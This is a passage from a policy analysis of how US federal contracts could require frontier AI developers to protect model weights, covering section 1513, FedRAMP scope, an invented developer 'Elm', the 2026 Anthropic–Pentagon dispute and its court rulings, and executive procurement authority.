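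A company takes on these duties when it uses the government's resources. If OpenAI's researchers copied restricted fusion data to their own servers, they would have to protect it there. If OpenAI only supplied a model for the platform, the Energy Department would secure the platform, and the order wouldn't require OpenAI to change anything in its own laboratory. The department could require such changes in an individual agreement, and it has reason to if a project adds something sensitive to the model itself.

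Much joint work takes place under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a type of contract that Congress created in the 1980s to bring federal research to industry. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay the company, while the company can also contribute money. By law, the laboratory must not disclose trade secrets that it gets from the company, and the two sides can keep the project's results private for up to five years. The two sides have to negotiate any requirements for how the company itself protects its secrets.

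Laboratories have valuable help to offer in that negotiation. From 2024 the nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, tested whether Claude could reveal dangerous nuclear information. It then helped Anthropic build a classifier, a program that separates worrying questions about weapons from harmless ones about power stations or medicine. NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so NNSA supplied a list of warning signs and Anthropic turned them into artificial test questions. In early tests the classifier sorted about 96% of them correctly. A developer can't buy that help elsewhere, and NNSA could reasonably offer more of it to companies that reach SL4. But NNSA also wants the classifier in use as soon as possible, and withholding help from a company with weak security would leave that company's model less safe.

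### Should a failed review cost a developer its contracts?

In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group in Washington, proposed that the government screen the most advanced models before release for their ability to assist cyberattacks and weapons development. Companies that failed would be ineligible for federal contracts. CAISI would lead work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. The rules would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI, according to Godoy's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

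The proposal would attach consequences to testing. A developer can currently stop working with CAISI and still sell to agencies, unless a solicitation favours tested models. The administration has accepted the principle of withholding business, since NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from June, tells defence and intelligence agencies to drop contractors that repeatedly act against its AI policies.

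The proposal is flawed as a way to protect weights, though, because it would screen for dangerous capabilities, and the models with the most dangerous capabilities are also the ones most worth stealing. If the government refused to buy from their developers, it could not use contracts to impose security duties on them, including any the Pentagon writes under section 1513. Agencies would also lose some of the best tools for defending their own networks.

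The review would work better for this purpose if a developer failed only when its security was too weak for its model's capability. CAISI would measure the capability and an inspector would check the security, but CAISI's agreements don't appear to include such inspections. The standard would also need to be achievable, since OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both fail if SL4 were required immediately.

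### Does early access make theft easier?

Access is much riskier when it requires a new copy of the weights. If testers send questions to a model on the developer's own servers, no new copy exists. Someone who stole a tester's password could misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards, but the developer could watch the account and close it. A classified network has no connection to the developer's ordinary servers, so somebody has to install the weights inside it. The developer then depends on other people to guard that copy.

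An extra copy can only add to the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing the original in a given year and an independent 1% chance of stealing the government's copy. The chance that they get at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9%. The government's copy adds less than a percentage point, because thieves would do better to target the company. If the developer improves its security until the risk to the original is also 1%, the total falls to about 2%, and the government's copy accounts for half of it. The objection is therefore fairly weak while developers remain near SL3, and it gets stronger as their security improves.

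The government's record gives some reason to doubt the 1%. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA, the agency whose director now designates covered models, and criminals and foreign states used some of them in attacks around the world. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI. These cases show that other states target these agencies and sometimes succeed, but they don't show that anyone could take terabytes of weights from a government system, because email is far less protected than a classified network and the NSA's tools were much smaller than a frontier model.

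The trusted partners may be the weaker point. They include companies that run critical infrastructure, whose security varies widely. The group that got into Mythos Preview in April used a contractor's access. If partners use a model through the developer's servers, a breach like that lets intruders use the model but doesn't give them its weights. The order doesn't specify how partners should access models.

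Tillipman raises a related concern that if one institution has early access to every covered model, a single breach there could expose several companies at once. The suggested remedy is to publish a common method and let accredited outside assessors do much of the testing, with the classified details kept separate. This would limit what a thief could get from any one place, but it would also create more places to attack, and a private assessor may be easier to break into than the NSA.

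Testers can avoid most of the problem by testing the model at the developer's site. CAISI could send cleared staff to a secure room there with their questions, and they would take away only the results. The draft SL5 standard requires the most sensitive weights to stay in a single building anyway. The developer would have to provide a room where officials could safely discuss classified threats, and the government would have to trust results from a computer that the developer controls.

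## Does the protection reach commercial weights or only the government's copy?

A developer that sells a model to an agency usually keeps other copies of the same or very similar weights. A thief needs only one copy, so the value of a security condition depends on how many copies it covers.

### Where the copies are

During training, a developer saves the weights at intervals as checkpoints so that it can resume after a fault. The final checkpoint becomes the master copy. Engineers load it onto the servers that answer customers' questions, often on many groups of chips in several buildings. Cloud companies that resell the model run more copies for their own customers. They may also install a copy in a government region, a part of their network reserved for agencies, or on a classified network with no connection to the rest of their network.

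Elm, an invented developer, trains its models in a data centre on land it leases from the Army. It sells access to its main model from its own servers elsewhere and through a partner cloud company, which also runs a copy for the Pentagon in a government region. Elm's Pentagon contract is worth $150 million. A newer, more capable model that nobody outside Elm has used is still on the training cluster.

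### Four ways to draw the line

Officials can define the reach of a security condition by the information a system holds, the site, the life cycle of the product they are buying, or the organisation that makes it. The table shows which of Elm's weights each rule would cover.

| Elm's weights | Information held | Site | Life cycle | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, training cluster | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
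| Main model, Elm's commercial servers | No | No | If the Pentagon's version has the same weights | Yes |
| Main model, partner's commercial cloud | No | No | If the Pentagon's version has the same weights | Only if Elm passes the duty on |
| Pentagon's version, government region | Yes | No | Yes | Only if Elm passes the duty on |
| Newer unreleased model | No | Yes | No | Yes |

FedRAMP, the rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and GSA's new AI clause all base protection on the information a system holds. Contracting officers like this approach because they know what information they are handing over. The protection can extend beyond the government region if the information moves outside it. For example, GSA's final text defines a "Government Usage Context", which *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes as records that exist because the government used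 the model and that reveal how it works. If Elm stored such records, it might have to protect the system that held them, but the master copy of the weights on the next rack would still not be government information.

Under President Biden's revoked data-centre order, protection depended mainly on the site. A site rule is easy to inspect, and it would protect Elm's newer model even though no agency has bought it. But Elm copies the weights to other buildings on the day it releases a model, and the rule wouldn't cover those copies. Under the Federal Register text, a dedicated space inside a larger structure also counts as a data centre, so a tenant might have had to meet the requirements in one hall but not in the next.

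A life-cycle rule covers the product the government buys and whatever the developer used to make it. It suits officials who worry about tampering, because corrupting a model during training corrupts every later copy. But it is hard to decide how far back the rule should reach. Elm's main model may depend on data from outside suppliers, open-source code and an earlier Elm model that graded its answers, and a rule that covered all of them would be hard to check.

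An organisation rule applies to the company as a whole. Officials can choose the companies by contract value or by what they build. The bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand uses contract value. Elm would qualify because its contract exceeds $100 million. It would have to report thefts within 72 hours and a material vulnerability in a model within seven days, according to Vincent. Mitch and colleagues sketch binding standards based on training compute instead. The strictest tier would apply to laboratories whose models take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

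Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), lists the theft of weights for "an artificial intelligence model" as a reportable incident and does not limit this to models the Pentagon uses. A separate item on supply-chain attacks applies only if the attack could affect the model "provided to the Department". On a plain reading, Elm would have to report a theft from its commercial servers even if the Pentagon ran a different version.

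Organisation rules can also cover too little or too much. A threshold based on contracts can miss a developer that sells through another company. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude through the software company Palantir in November 2024, about eight months before Anthropic signed its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office. A developer could also set up a subsidiary for federal work and argue that the parent company, which has the training cluster, isn't the contractor. But a rule that covered all of Google or Microsoft would include email and office software that has nothing to do with frontier models. The drafters would need to cover all of a company's frontier weights and exclude its unrelated products.

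### How approved clouds leave the laboratory out

Agencies can use OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude through approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues observe that selling through such a service doesn't extend the full set of controls to the systems on which a developer builds its models.

The gap follows from FedRAMP's authorisation boundary. When Elm delivers finished weights to its partner, the partner loads them onto systems that an assessor has already examined. Elm's training cluster is outside the boundary, so FedRAMP doesn't require anyone to check who can copy checkpoints there. Elm may still protect the cluster well, but the government's approval isn't evidence that it does.

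Whether this is a serious fault depends on what the government is trying to prevent. One reason Mitch and colleagues give for a security scheme is to ensure the integrity of models that agencies use for high-risk decisions, such as analysing Top Secret intelligence. For that purpose, officials need to secure the government's version and the systems that produced it, and they can largely ignore the copies that serve ordinary customers. Another reason is to prevent a catastrophe after a theft. A thief who wants to build a weapon or attack a power grid can use the commercial copy, so every copy needs protection.

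### Are the government's weights different?

Anthropic's models for the government differ from its commercial ones, at least for classified work. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced custom models that only people working in classified environments may use. They refuse less often when given classified material, and they are better at reading intelligence documents and at languages that matter to national security agencies.

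Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026, after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk following a dispute over military uses of Claude. The company's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a "custom fine-tuned version" of Claude for classified networks. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the weights. The judge's decision, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, says the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 and gets the models through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

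*Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a commentary on the case, summarises a sworn declaration by Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy, which says that staff with security clearances first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet, a commercial model, for the classified environment. The company later developed Claude Gov at its own expense. Anthropic hands each finished version to an outside cloud provider and can't access or alter it afterwards. The cloud provider and the Pentagon's security reviewers must inspect and approve any new version before it replaces the old one. Anthropic also told an appeals court that it has no "kill switch" and can't see what its models do once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The government no longer disputes that Anthropic lacks this access.

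This arrangement protects the classified copy from an intruder in Anthropic's own network, because the two are not connected. For the same reason, the Pentagon's efforts to secure its copy do not make Anthropic's network safer. The arrangement also means that a contract term requiring Anthropic to guard the classified copy would be largely pointless unless it bound the cloud provider too.

A thief might not care much that the weights differ. Fine-tuning normally adjusts a model's behaviour and leaves most of its abilities in place, so whoever stole the commercial model would have most of what makes Claude Gov valuable. The classified version might reveal something about what intelligence agencies want, and it would be more convenient because it refuses fewer requests, but anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to refuse less.

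Government customers outside the classified networks are more likely to use the same weights as commercial customers. Ramasamy said that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had used the commercial version of Claude and run into its guardrails. Anthropic then worked to give the agency a version with fewer guardrails, which may have required new weights or only changes to the filters around the model.

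If any of the eight companies that agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks installed an unmodified commercial model there, the Pentagon would be guarding a copy of the same weights the company runs on its ordinary servers.

### What "covered" means in section 1513

Which copies the Pentagon's future security rules under section 1513 will reach depends on two definitions and one limiting clause. According to the text in AGORA, "covered" technology means an AI system acquired by the Pentagon and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle of such system". Congress listed examples:

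- source code
- the trained system's numerical parameters, including model weights
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop it
- the data used to develop it
- software for evaluating its trustworthiness

A "covered entity" is anyone with a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon "under which" it develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology.

There is a good argument that the rules reach Elm's training cluster. A developer keeps its training data, source code and methods when the Pentagon buys access to a finished model, so listing them would achieve very little if the rules stopped at the government region. Congress also told the Pentagon to match security to the national security and foreign policy risks of theft, and to weigh the harm of slowing AI development. Guarding a finished copy in a government region hardly slows development, so that harm is worth weighing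 only if the rules can apply where developers do their research.

The broad reading applies even if the Pentagon's version is a custom one. Elm's commercial weights would then not be the parameters of the system that the Pentagon acquired, but if Elm had made that system by fine-tuning its commercial model, they would be a component involved in developing it. The definition could therefore cover the commercial weights both on the training cluster and on the servers that Elm uses for ordinary customers.

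The narrow reading starts from the words "acquired by the Department". Every component on the list has to belong to the life cycle of "such system", and Congress described the framework's purpose as reducing risks to the Pentagon from using the technology. The Congressional Research Service describes the section as covering "DOD" AI systems. The words "under which" may matter even more. If Elm trained its model with its own money before signing any contract, it arguably didn't develop the model under a Pentagon contract. It only deploys it under one, so the rules would apply to deployment.

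The tailoring clause supports this reading, but less strongly than it might appear. Requirements must, "to the extent practicable, be narrowly tailored" to the specific covered technologies that an entity develops, deploys, stores or hosts, and they must suit each of those tasks. A company could argue that a rule for its whole laboratory isn't narrow. Officials could answer that the clause adjusts the duties for covered technology but doesn't determine what is covered, and that it lists development among the tasks to regulate.

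The text seems to permit a rule that reaches the training environment without clearly requiring one. The definition of covered technology is hard to square with the narrow reading, and the phrase "under which" is hard to square with the broad one. Basumallik and colleagues treat the section as at least as concerned with national security risks as with the downsides of slowing AI, which would favour a broader rule. The Pentagon could remove much of the doubt when it amends its contract rules, by stating whether a purchased model's components include the weights it was derived from. If it doesn't, a contractor that wants to spend less will choose the narrow reading.

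### How much does securing one copy help?

Suppose thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the government's copy of Elm's main model in a given year, a 20% chance of stealing a commercial copy, and a 10% chance of stealing the training copy. These figures are invented. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90), or 31.6%. The table shows how that chance changes if Elm and its partners cut some of the risks to 1%.

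| Copies with the risk cut to 1% | Chance that thieves get at least one copy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6% |
| Government | 28.7% |
| Training | 24.8% |
| Government and training | 21.6% |
| Commercial | 15.4% |
| Commercial and training | 6.9% |
| All three | 3.0% |

An information rule would normally secure only the government's copy, leaving the total risk at 28.7%. Elm would reduce the commercial risk from 20% to 16%, which would bring the total to 28.2%. A life-cycle rule would lower the total to 21.6% if it covered the training cluster but not the commercial service. The total would fall to 3.0% only if the condition covered every copy, including those on the partner's cloud.

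Real risks wouldn't be independent. A corrupt engineer, for instance, might be able to reach both the training cluster and the commercial servers. If the risks overlapped as much as possible, every successful theft would include a commercial copy, so the total would be 20% and securing the government's copy wouldn't reduce it. However the risks overlap, cutting the risk to the government's copy from 5% to 1% can't lower the total by more than four percentage points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on assuming independence.

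Thieves may also change their target. If Elm made the government's copy much harder to steal and attackers turned to its commercial service instead, raising the risk there from 20% to 23%, the total risk would be 31.4% and almost all of the gain would be lost.

The example counts only thefts of weights. The government has other good reasons to protect its own version, such as keeping its secrets and making sure nobody has tampered with the model its analysts rely on. An agency that secured only the government region could achieve both aims fairly well and still do little to prevent the weights from being stolen.

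### One product line or two?

A condition that covers only the government's copy could still improve the security of the developer's other copies if the developer found it easier to treat them all alike. This happened with accessibility under section 508, the precedent Tillipman cites, because vendors found one product line cheaper than two.

Some protections for model weights could spread to commercial copies in the same way. If Elm builds a restricted software interface to the weights of the Pentagon's version and logs every access, it can reuse the design on its commercial servers at little extra cost. Engineers would rather maintain one system than two, and an employee Elm has vetted for federal work is just as trustworthy on another project. Most of these measures belong to SL3.

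The isolated networks and strict limits on outgoing data in SL4 and SL5 slow every researcher who has to work with them, whereas an accessible menu doesn't make a product worse for anyone else. Suppose a separate government version costs Elm $50 million a year, and extending its controls to the commercial and training systems would cost $30 million in staff and equipment. Elm would save money by extending them only if the delay to its research cost less than $20 million, which is less than a day's revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual sales.

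Accessibility also spread because other large customers asked for it. A bank that uses Elm's model has good reason to ask how Elm protects the bank's data, but much less reason to ask about the weights, since most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

Some federal terms reach the developer anyway, through its commercial contract with the main contractor. A main contractor can face a False Claims Act case if its supplier's failure makes a certification false, so it has reason to write federal duties into its agreements with the developer. Tillipman's examples include incident reporting, cooperation with audits, limits on training with government data, and data segregation. None of these requires the developer to protect its original weights, and having to segregate the government's data may encourage the developer to build a separate version of the model.

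Developers already normally keep the government's copy separate for the most sensitive work. Classified networks require this, and Anthropic maintains a custom model for reasons unrelated to theft. Once a developer is paying for two versions, it no longer saves money by giving both the same security. Federal security requirements are more likely to protect commercial weights when the customer is a civilian agency, because the developer may be selling the same model to everyone through the same kind of cloud service.

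Crowell & Moring is more optimistic about section 1513. It expects the rules to significantly affect security standards in the general market and thinks they may help set de facto standards outside the national security sector. The Pentagon's written requirements could well spread further than compliance with them, because there are still few detailed standards for protecting weights. If the Pentagon wrote good ones, insurers, investors and other governments could use them instead of developing their own.

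A walled-off version also has advantages for the government, which can demand SL5 for one finished copy without slowing anyone's research. A developer is much more likely to agree to that than to SL5 for its whole laboratory. The Pentagon could accept a walled-off version for its own work and add a less demanding term for the original. For instance, it could require SL3 now and SL4 by a fixed date for the purchased weights and any weights they derive from, wherever they are, and require Elm to impose the same duty on its cloud partner.

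That contract still wouldn't cover Elm's newer model, the one a rival state would most want. To cover it, the Pentagon would need a term that applied to any model above a certain capability, whether or not it had bought the model. Elm could reasonably object to a customer setting the rules for a product it isn't buying.

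## Can a frontier developer refuse?

A developer that dislikes a contract's security terms can turn the contract down. Whether it can realistically do so depends on how much the contract is worth, how much the security would cost, and what else the government might do in response.

### When accepting pays

A company that considers only its own interests should accept a condition if

P + R + X > S + D

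P is the profit from the contract, and R is the reputation the company gains by accepting. X is the expected loss it avoids by not being excluded from other business, so a 10% chance of losing $1 billion counts as $100 million. S is the direct cost of the security, such as staff and equipment, and D is the cost of slower research.

For the largest developers, P is tiny. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, Fortune reported in December, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. An agreement the size of Anthropic's would add about 0.2% to that. Developers' total federal income is larger, because agencies also buy their models through cloud companies and integrators, but reliable figures for the federal share of their revenue are hard to find.

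Suppose an agency offers a company with $50 billion in revenue a contract worth $100 million a year, of which the company would keep 30% as profit. The other figures in the table are invented.

| $ million a year | Condition covers the government's copy | Condition covers all frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contract profit (P) | 30 | 30 |
| Reputation (R) | 20 | 20 |
| Direct cost of security (S) | 25 | 150 |
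| Slower research (D) | 0 | 500 |
| Result before counting exclusion | +25 | −600 |

The $500 million for slower research is only 1% of the company's revenue. Extending the condition to all the weights makes it 26 times as expensive to meet, but the agency still buys the same product at the same price. The agency would have to raise the contract to about $2.1 billion a year for payment alone to make the wider condition worthwhile for the company. Better security everywhere might impress other customers more, but R would have to rise from $20 million to $620 million to cover the shortfall.

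A smaller developer might decide differently. If its revenue were $1 billion, losing 1% of that to slower research would cost it $10 million. The contract profit would easily cover that loss, though perhaps not the staff and equipment. But the models most worth stealing probably belong to the largest companies, which have little financial reason to accept a condition on all their weights unless X is large.

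### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the government was about what the Pentagon could do with Claude, not how Anthropic protected it. Anthropic had already accepted strict security terms for its government work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude also received the highest federal cloud approvals for unclassified work.

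The Pentagon's AI office signed its agreement with Anthropic the following month. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, describes it as an other transaction agreement, a federal deal that falls outside most procurement rules. The parties to such a deal negotiate their own terms for settling disputes and ending it.

Anthropic's usage policy had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks on a wider rollout, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language in every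 contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

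About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform the same day. NNSA, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, issued stop-work orders. Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March.

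### What the courts decided

Hegseth issued one designation under each of two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One case went to a federal district court in San Francisco, which also considered the wider bans. The other went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
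| 26 March | District court | Temporarily blocked the wider bans and one designation | To restore the position before 27 February while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the other designation | Reluctance to override military judgement during a conflict |
| 27 August | District court | Struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | Retaliation for speech, lack of fair process and misuse of the procurement law |
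| 25 September | D.C. Circuit, 2–1 | Upheld the other designation | A contractor can be a supply-chain risk without hostile intent |

In August, District Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising its position, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond first. The law behind this designation, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit that definition and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another AI supplier.

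The D.C. Circuit considered the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose definition of supply-chain risk includes manipulating a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that the definition required bad intent. The majority disagreed, saying the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

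Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, worries that officials could use the law to coerce suppliers. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position. It accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business" but says Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

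For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The D.C. Circuit's decision did not overturn Lin's ruling against the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). As of 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

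### What refusal cost Anthropic

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement.

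Anthropic made that estimate while trying to persuade a judge to stop the measures. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the court had blocked most of the measures by then. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions, whereas Lin treated losses of that size as a forecast in the August ruling. The actual loss is therefore uncertain and may be much smaller than Anthropic feared.

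But a company deciding whether to refuse must rely on a forecast of the consequences. In the earlier example, the benefits of accepting a condition on all the developer's weights fell $600 million short of the costs. If the developer thought refusal carried a 30% chance of losing $2 billion, X would be $600 million and it would break even by accepting. Above 30%, it should accept. A large developer that fears exclusion could therefore accept a condition that no ordinary contract would justify.

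The government might not treat a refusal over security so harshly. Anthropic refused on principle and in public, and Trump and Hegseth responded the same way. A developer that refused SL4 would mostly be objecting to expense and delay, which the two sides could negotiate without much publicity. But if the government did retaliate, a developer that had not objected publicly would find it harder to rely on Lin's free-speech reasoning.

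The 2018 law might fit poor security better than it fitted Anthropic's usage policy. An intruder who can copy weights may also be able to alter them, and such tampering is close to the sabotage the law describes. However, officials would have to connect the weakness to systems the government uses. If someone stole a commercial copy of Claude, the Pentagon's own copy would be unchanged.

Reputational concerns would probably favour accepting a security condition, since few employees or customers would protest against a company agreeing to guard its models better. They did not favour accepting the Pentagon's terms on use. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's announcement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped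 make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. OpenAI amended the deal within days.

### Pressure through customers

A developer can also lose business by refusing a condition in a contract it never signed, because companies that resell its model can pass on the terms of their federal contracts. Tillipman's example is the Energy Department's clause on unbiased AI, which applies to subcontractors at every tier.

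The Anthropic dispute shows how fast this pressure can spread. Soon after the designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to write the ban on Anthropic's products into all current and future contracts. Someone at the State Department called on colleagues in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

An agency could use the same channel for weight security. If the Pentagon required its cloud suppliers to offer only models whose original weights had SL4 protection, the developer would have to comply or lose that part of the cloud company's business. X in the inequality would then include every customer that needed the developer's model for federal work. But a cloud company profits from selling the model, so it might fight the requirement instead of passing it on.

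Refusing also carries a risk under NSPM-11, the June memorandum on dropping contractors that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. The memorandum covers contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor, so a developer could not avoid this risk by selling through an integrator such as Palantir.

Agencies may end contracts under the instruction only where the law allows, and it does not cover civilian agencies. Declining a single contract would hardly amount to a pattern. The instruction would cover a refusal to protect model weights only if the refusal conflicted with one of the memorandum's policies. A cautious developer might still worry, because officials make the first judgement and a legal challenge could take months.

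### Do contractors ever walk away?

Tillipman's view is that contractors fight over terms but rarely leave, while RAND warns that strict terms could drive developers away. The history of CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors, supports Tillipman's view more than RAND's. Industry pressure narrowed the scheme and delayed its introduction for years, but defence suppliers didn't leave in large numbers. When the administration began requiring contractors to certify that they had no unlawful diversity programmes, opponents challenged the requirement in court.

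Anthropic's behaviour fits both accounts. It let a deadline pass instead of accepting terms it opposed, despite the government's threat to exclude it. But it did not give up on the federal market. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree, and they kept exchanging draft contract language. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". When no deal followed, Anthropic sued to keep its right to compete for government work.

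RAND's warning is most persuasive for conditions that a developer can't soften, such as immediate SL4 protection for every copy of its weights. Most government terms are easier to negotiate. A developer facing an SL4 requirement would probably ask for a later deadline, a weaker standard or a rule that covered only the government's copy. Officials should therefore worry more about developers negotiating away the protection for commercial weights than about developers leaving.

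### How much does the government need them?

The government also loses something when a developer refuses. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude, and that if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. Claude was reportedly already proposing targets for the war in Iran through Palantir's Maven system.

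Officials kept working with Anthropic even after they had called it a security risk. In April 2026, senior White House officials talked with Amodei about collaborating on Mythos, and Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. A developer with a model that agencies badly want can therefore refuse one federal demand and still keep some bargaining power.

Whether a developer can refuse depends on how easily agencies can switch suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", and by May eight companies had agreed to supply AI for its classified networks. Each new supplier makes it easier for the Pentagon to exclude any one of them.

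Competition between suppliers helps the government less if it wants SL4. OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to fall short of it, so an agency that dropped one for refusing would not get SL4 by switching to the other. The threat to drop a developer would become much more credible once one leading developer met the standard. That gives the government good reason to help one company reach SL4 early, even at some expense, because the others could no longer say that it was impossible.

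### Would it help if every developer accepted?

Competition can push developers towards accepting government terms. Altman told OpenAI's employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." But competition can also push developers towards refusing a security condition that would slow their research, because a competitor that refused it could move faster.

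The company in the earlier example loses $500 million a year from slower research. Suppose $100 million of this comes from releasing products later, and the other $400 million is sales that go to a rival that has not slowed down. The table shows the company's result when it has one identical rival and the government does not punish refusal.

| $ million a year | Rival accepts | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
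| Company accepts | −200 | −600 |
| Company refuses | +400 | 0 |

If both companies accept, neither takes sales from the other, and each loses $200 million instead of $600 million. They still bear the cost of the security and of releasing products later. But each would do $600 million better by refusing, whatever its rival did, so a promise to accept together probably wouldn't last unless something enforced it.

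The government could make the condition take effect only after both companies had signed, and lapse if either left. A company that refused would then release its rival too, so it couldn't gain sales from the rival's delay. Because a company would lose $200 million a year by signing and nothing by refusing, the government would need to offer or threaten slightly more than $200 million a year per company to get both to sign, compared with $600 million if each decided alone. A government arrangement would also be safer than a private pact between competitors to slow their research, which could break antitrust law.

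The arrangement would have to include every serious competitor. A developer with little federal business might see no reason to join, and a foreign developer would be outside it. If a foreign rival took half of the $400 million in sales from each American company, joint acceptance would cost each company $400 million a year instead of $200 million.

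## Which conditions can the executive impose without a new statute?

An agency can put a security term in a single contract without a new law. Since *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), courts have treated the government much like any other buyer, free to choose its suppliers and set its terms. To order every agency to use the same term, a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution. Presidents have usually based such orders on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act.

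### How courts read the Procurement Act

Under section 101, the Act's purpose is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services. Section 121(a) lets the president prescribe policies that he "considers necessary to carry out" the Act. Some courts read the two sections together and allow any presidential policy with a close enough link, or nexus, to economy and efficiency in contracting. Others treat section 101 as only a statement of purpose, so a president's policy must carry out some other provision of the Act that grants a specific power.

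The nexus test comes from *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). To slow inflation, President Jimmy Carter required companies with federal contracts above $5 million to certify that they followed his otherwise voluntary wage and price standards. The D.C. Circuit allowed this because lower prices would save the government money, but it warned that presidents did not have unlimited power to set such conditions. The standards applied to a company's overall pay and prices, including its private business, so *Kahn* is the best precedent for a security condition that covers more than the government's own copy of a model.

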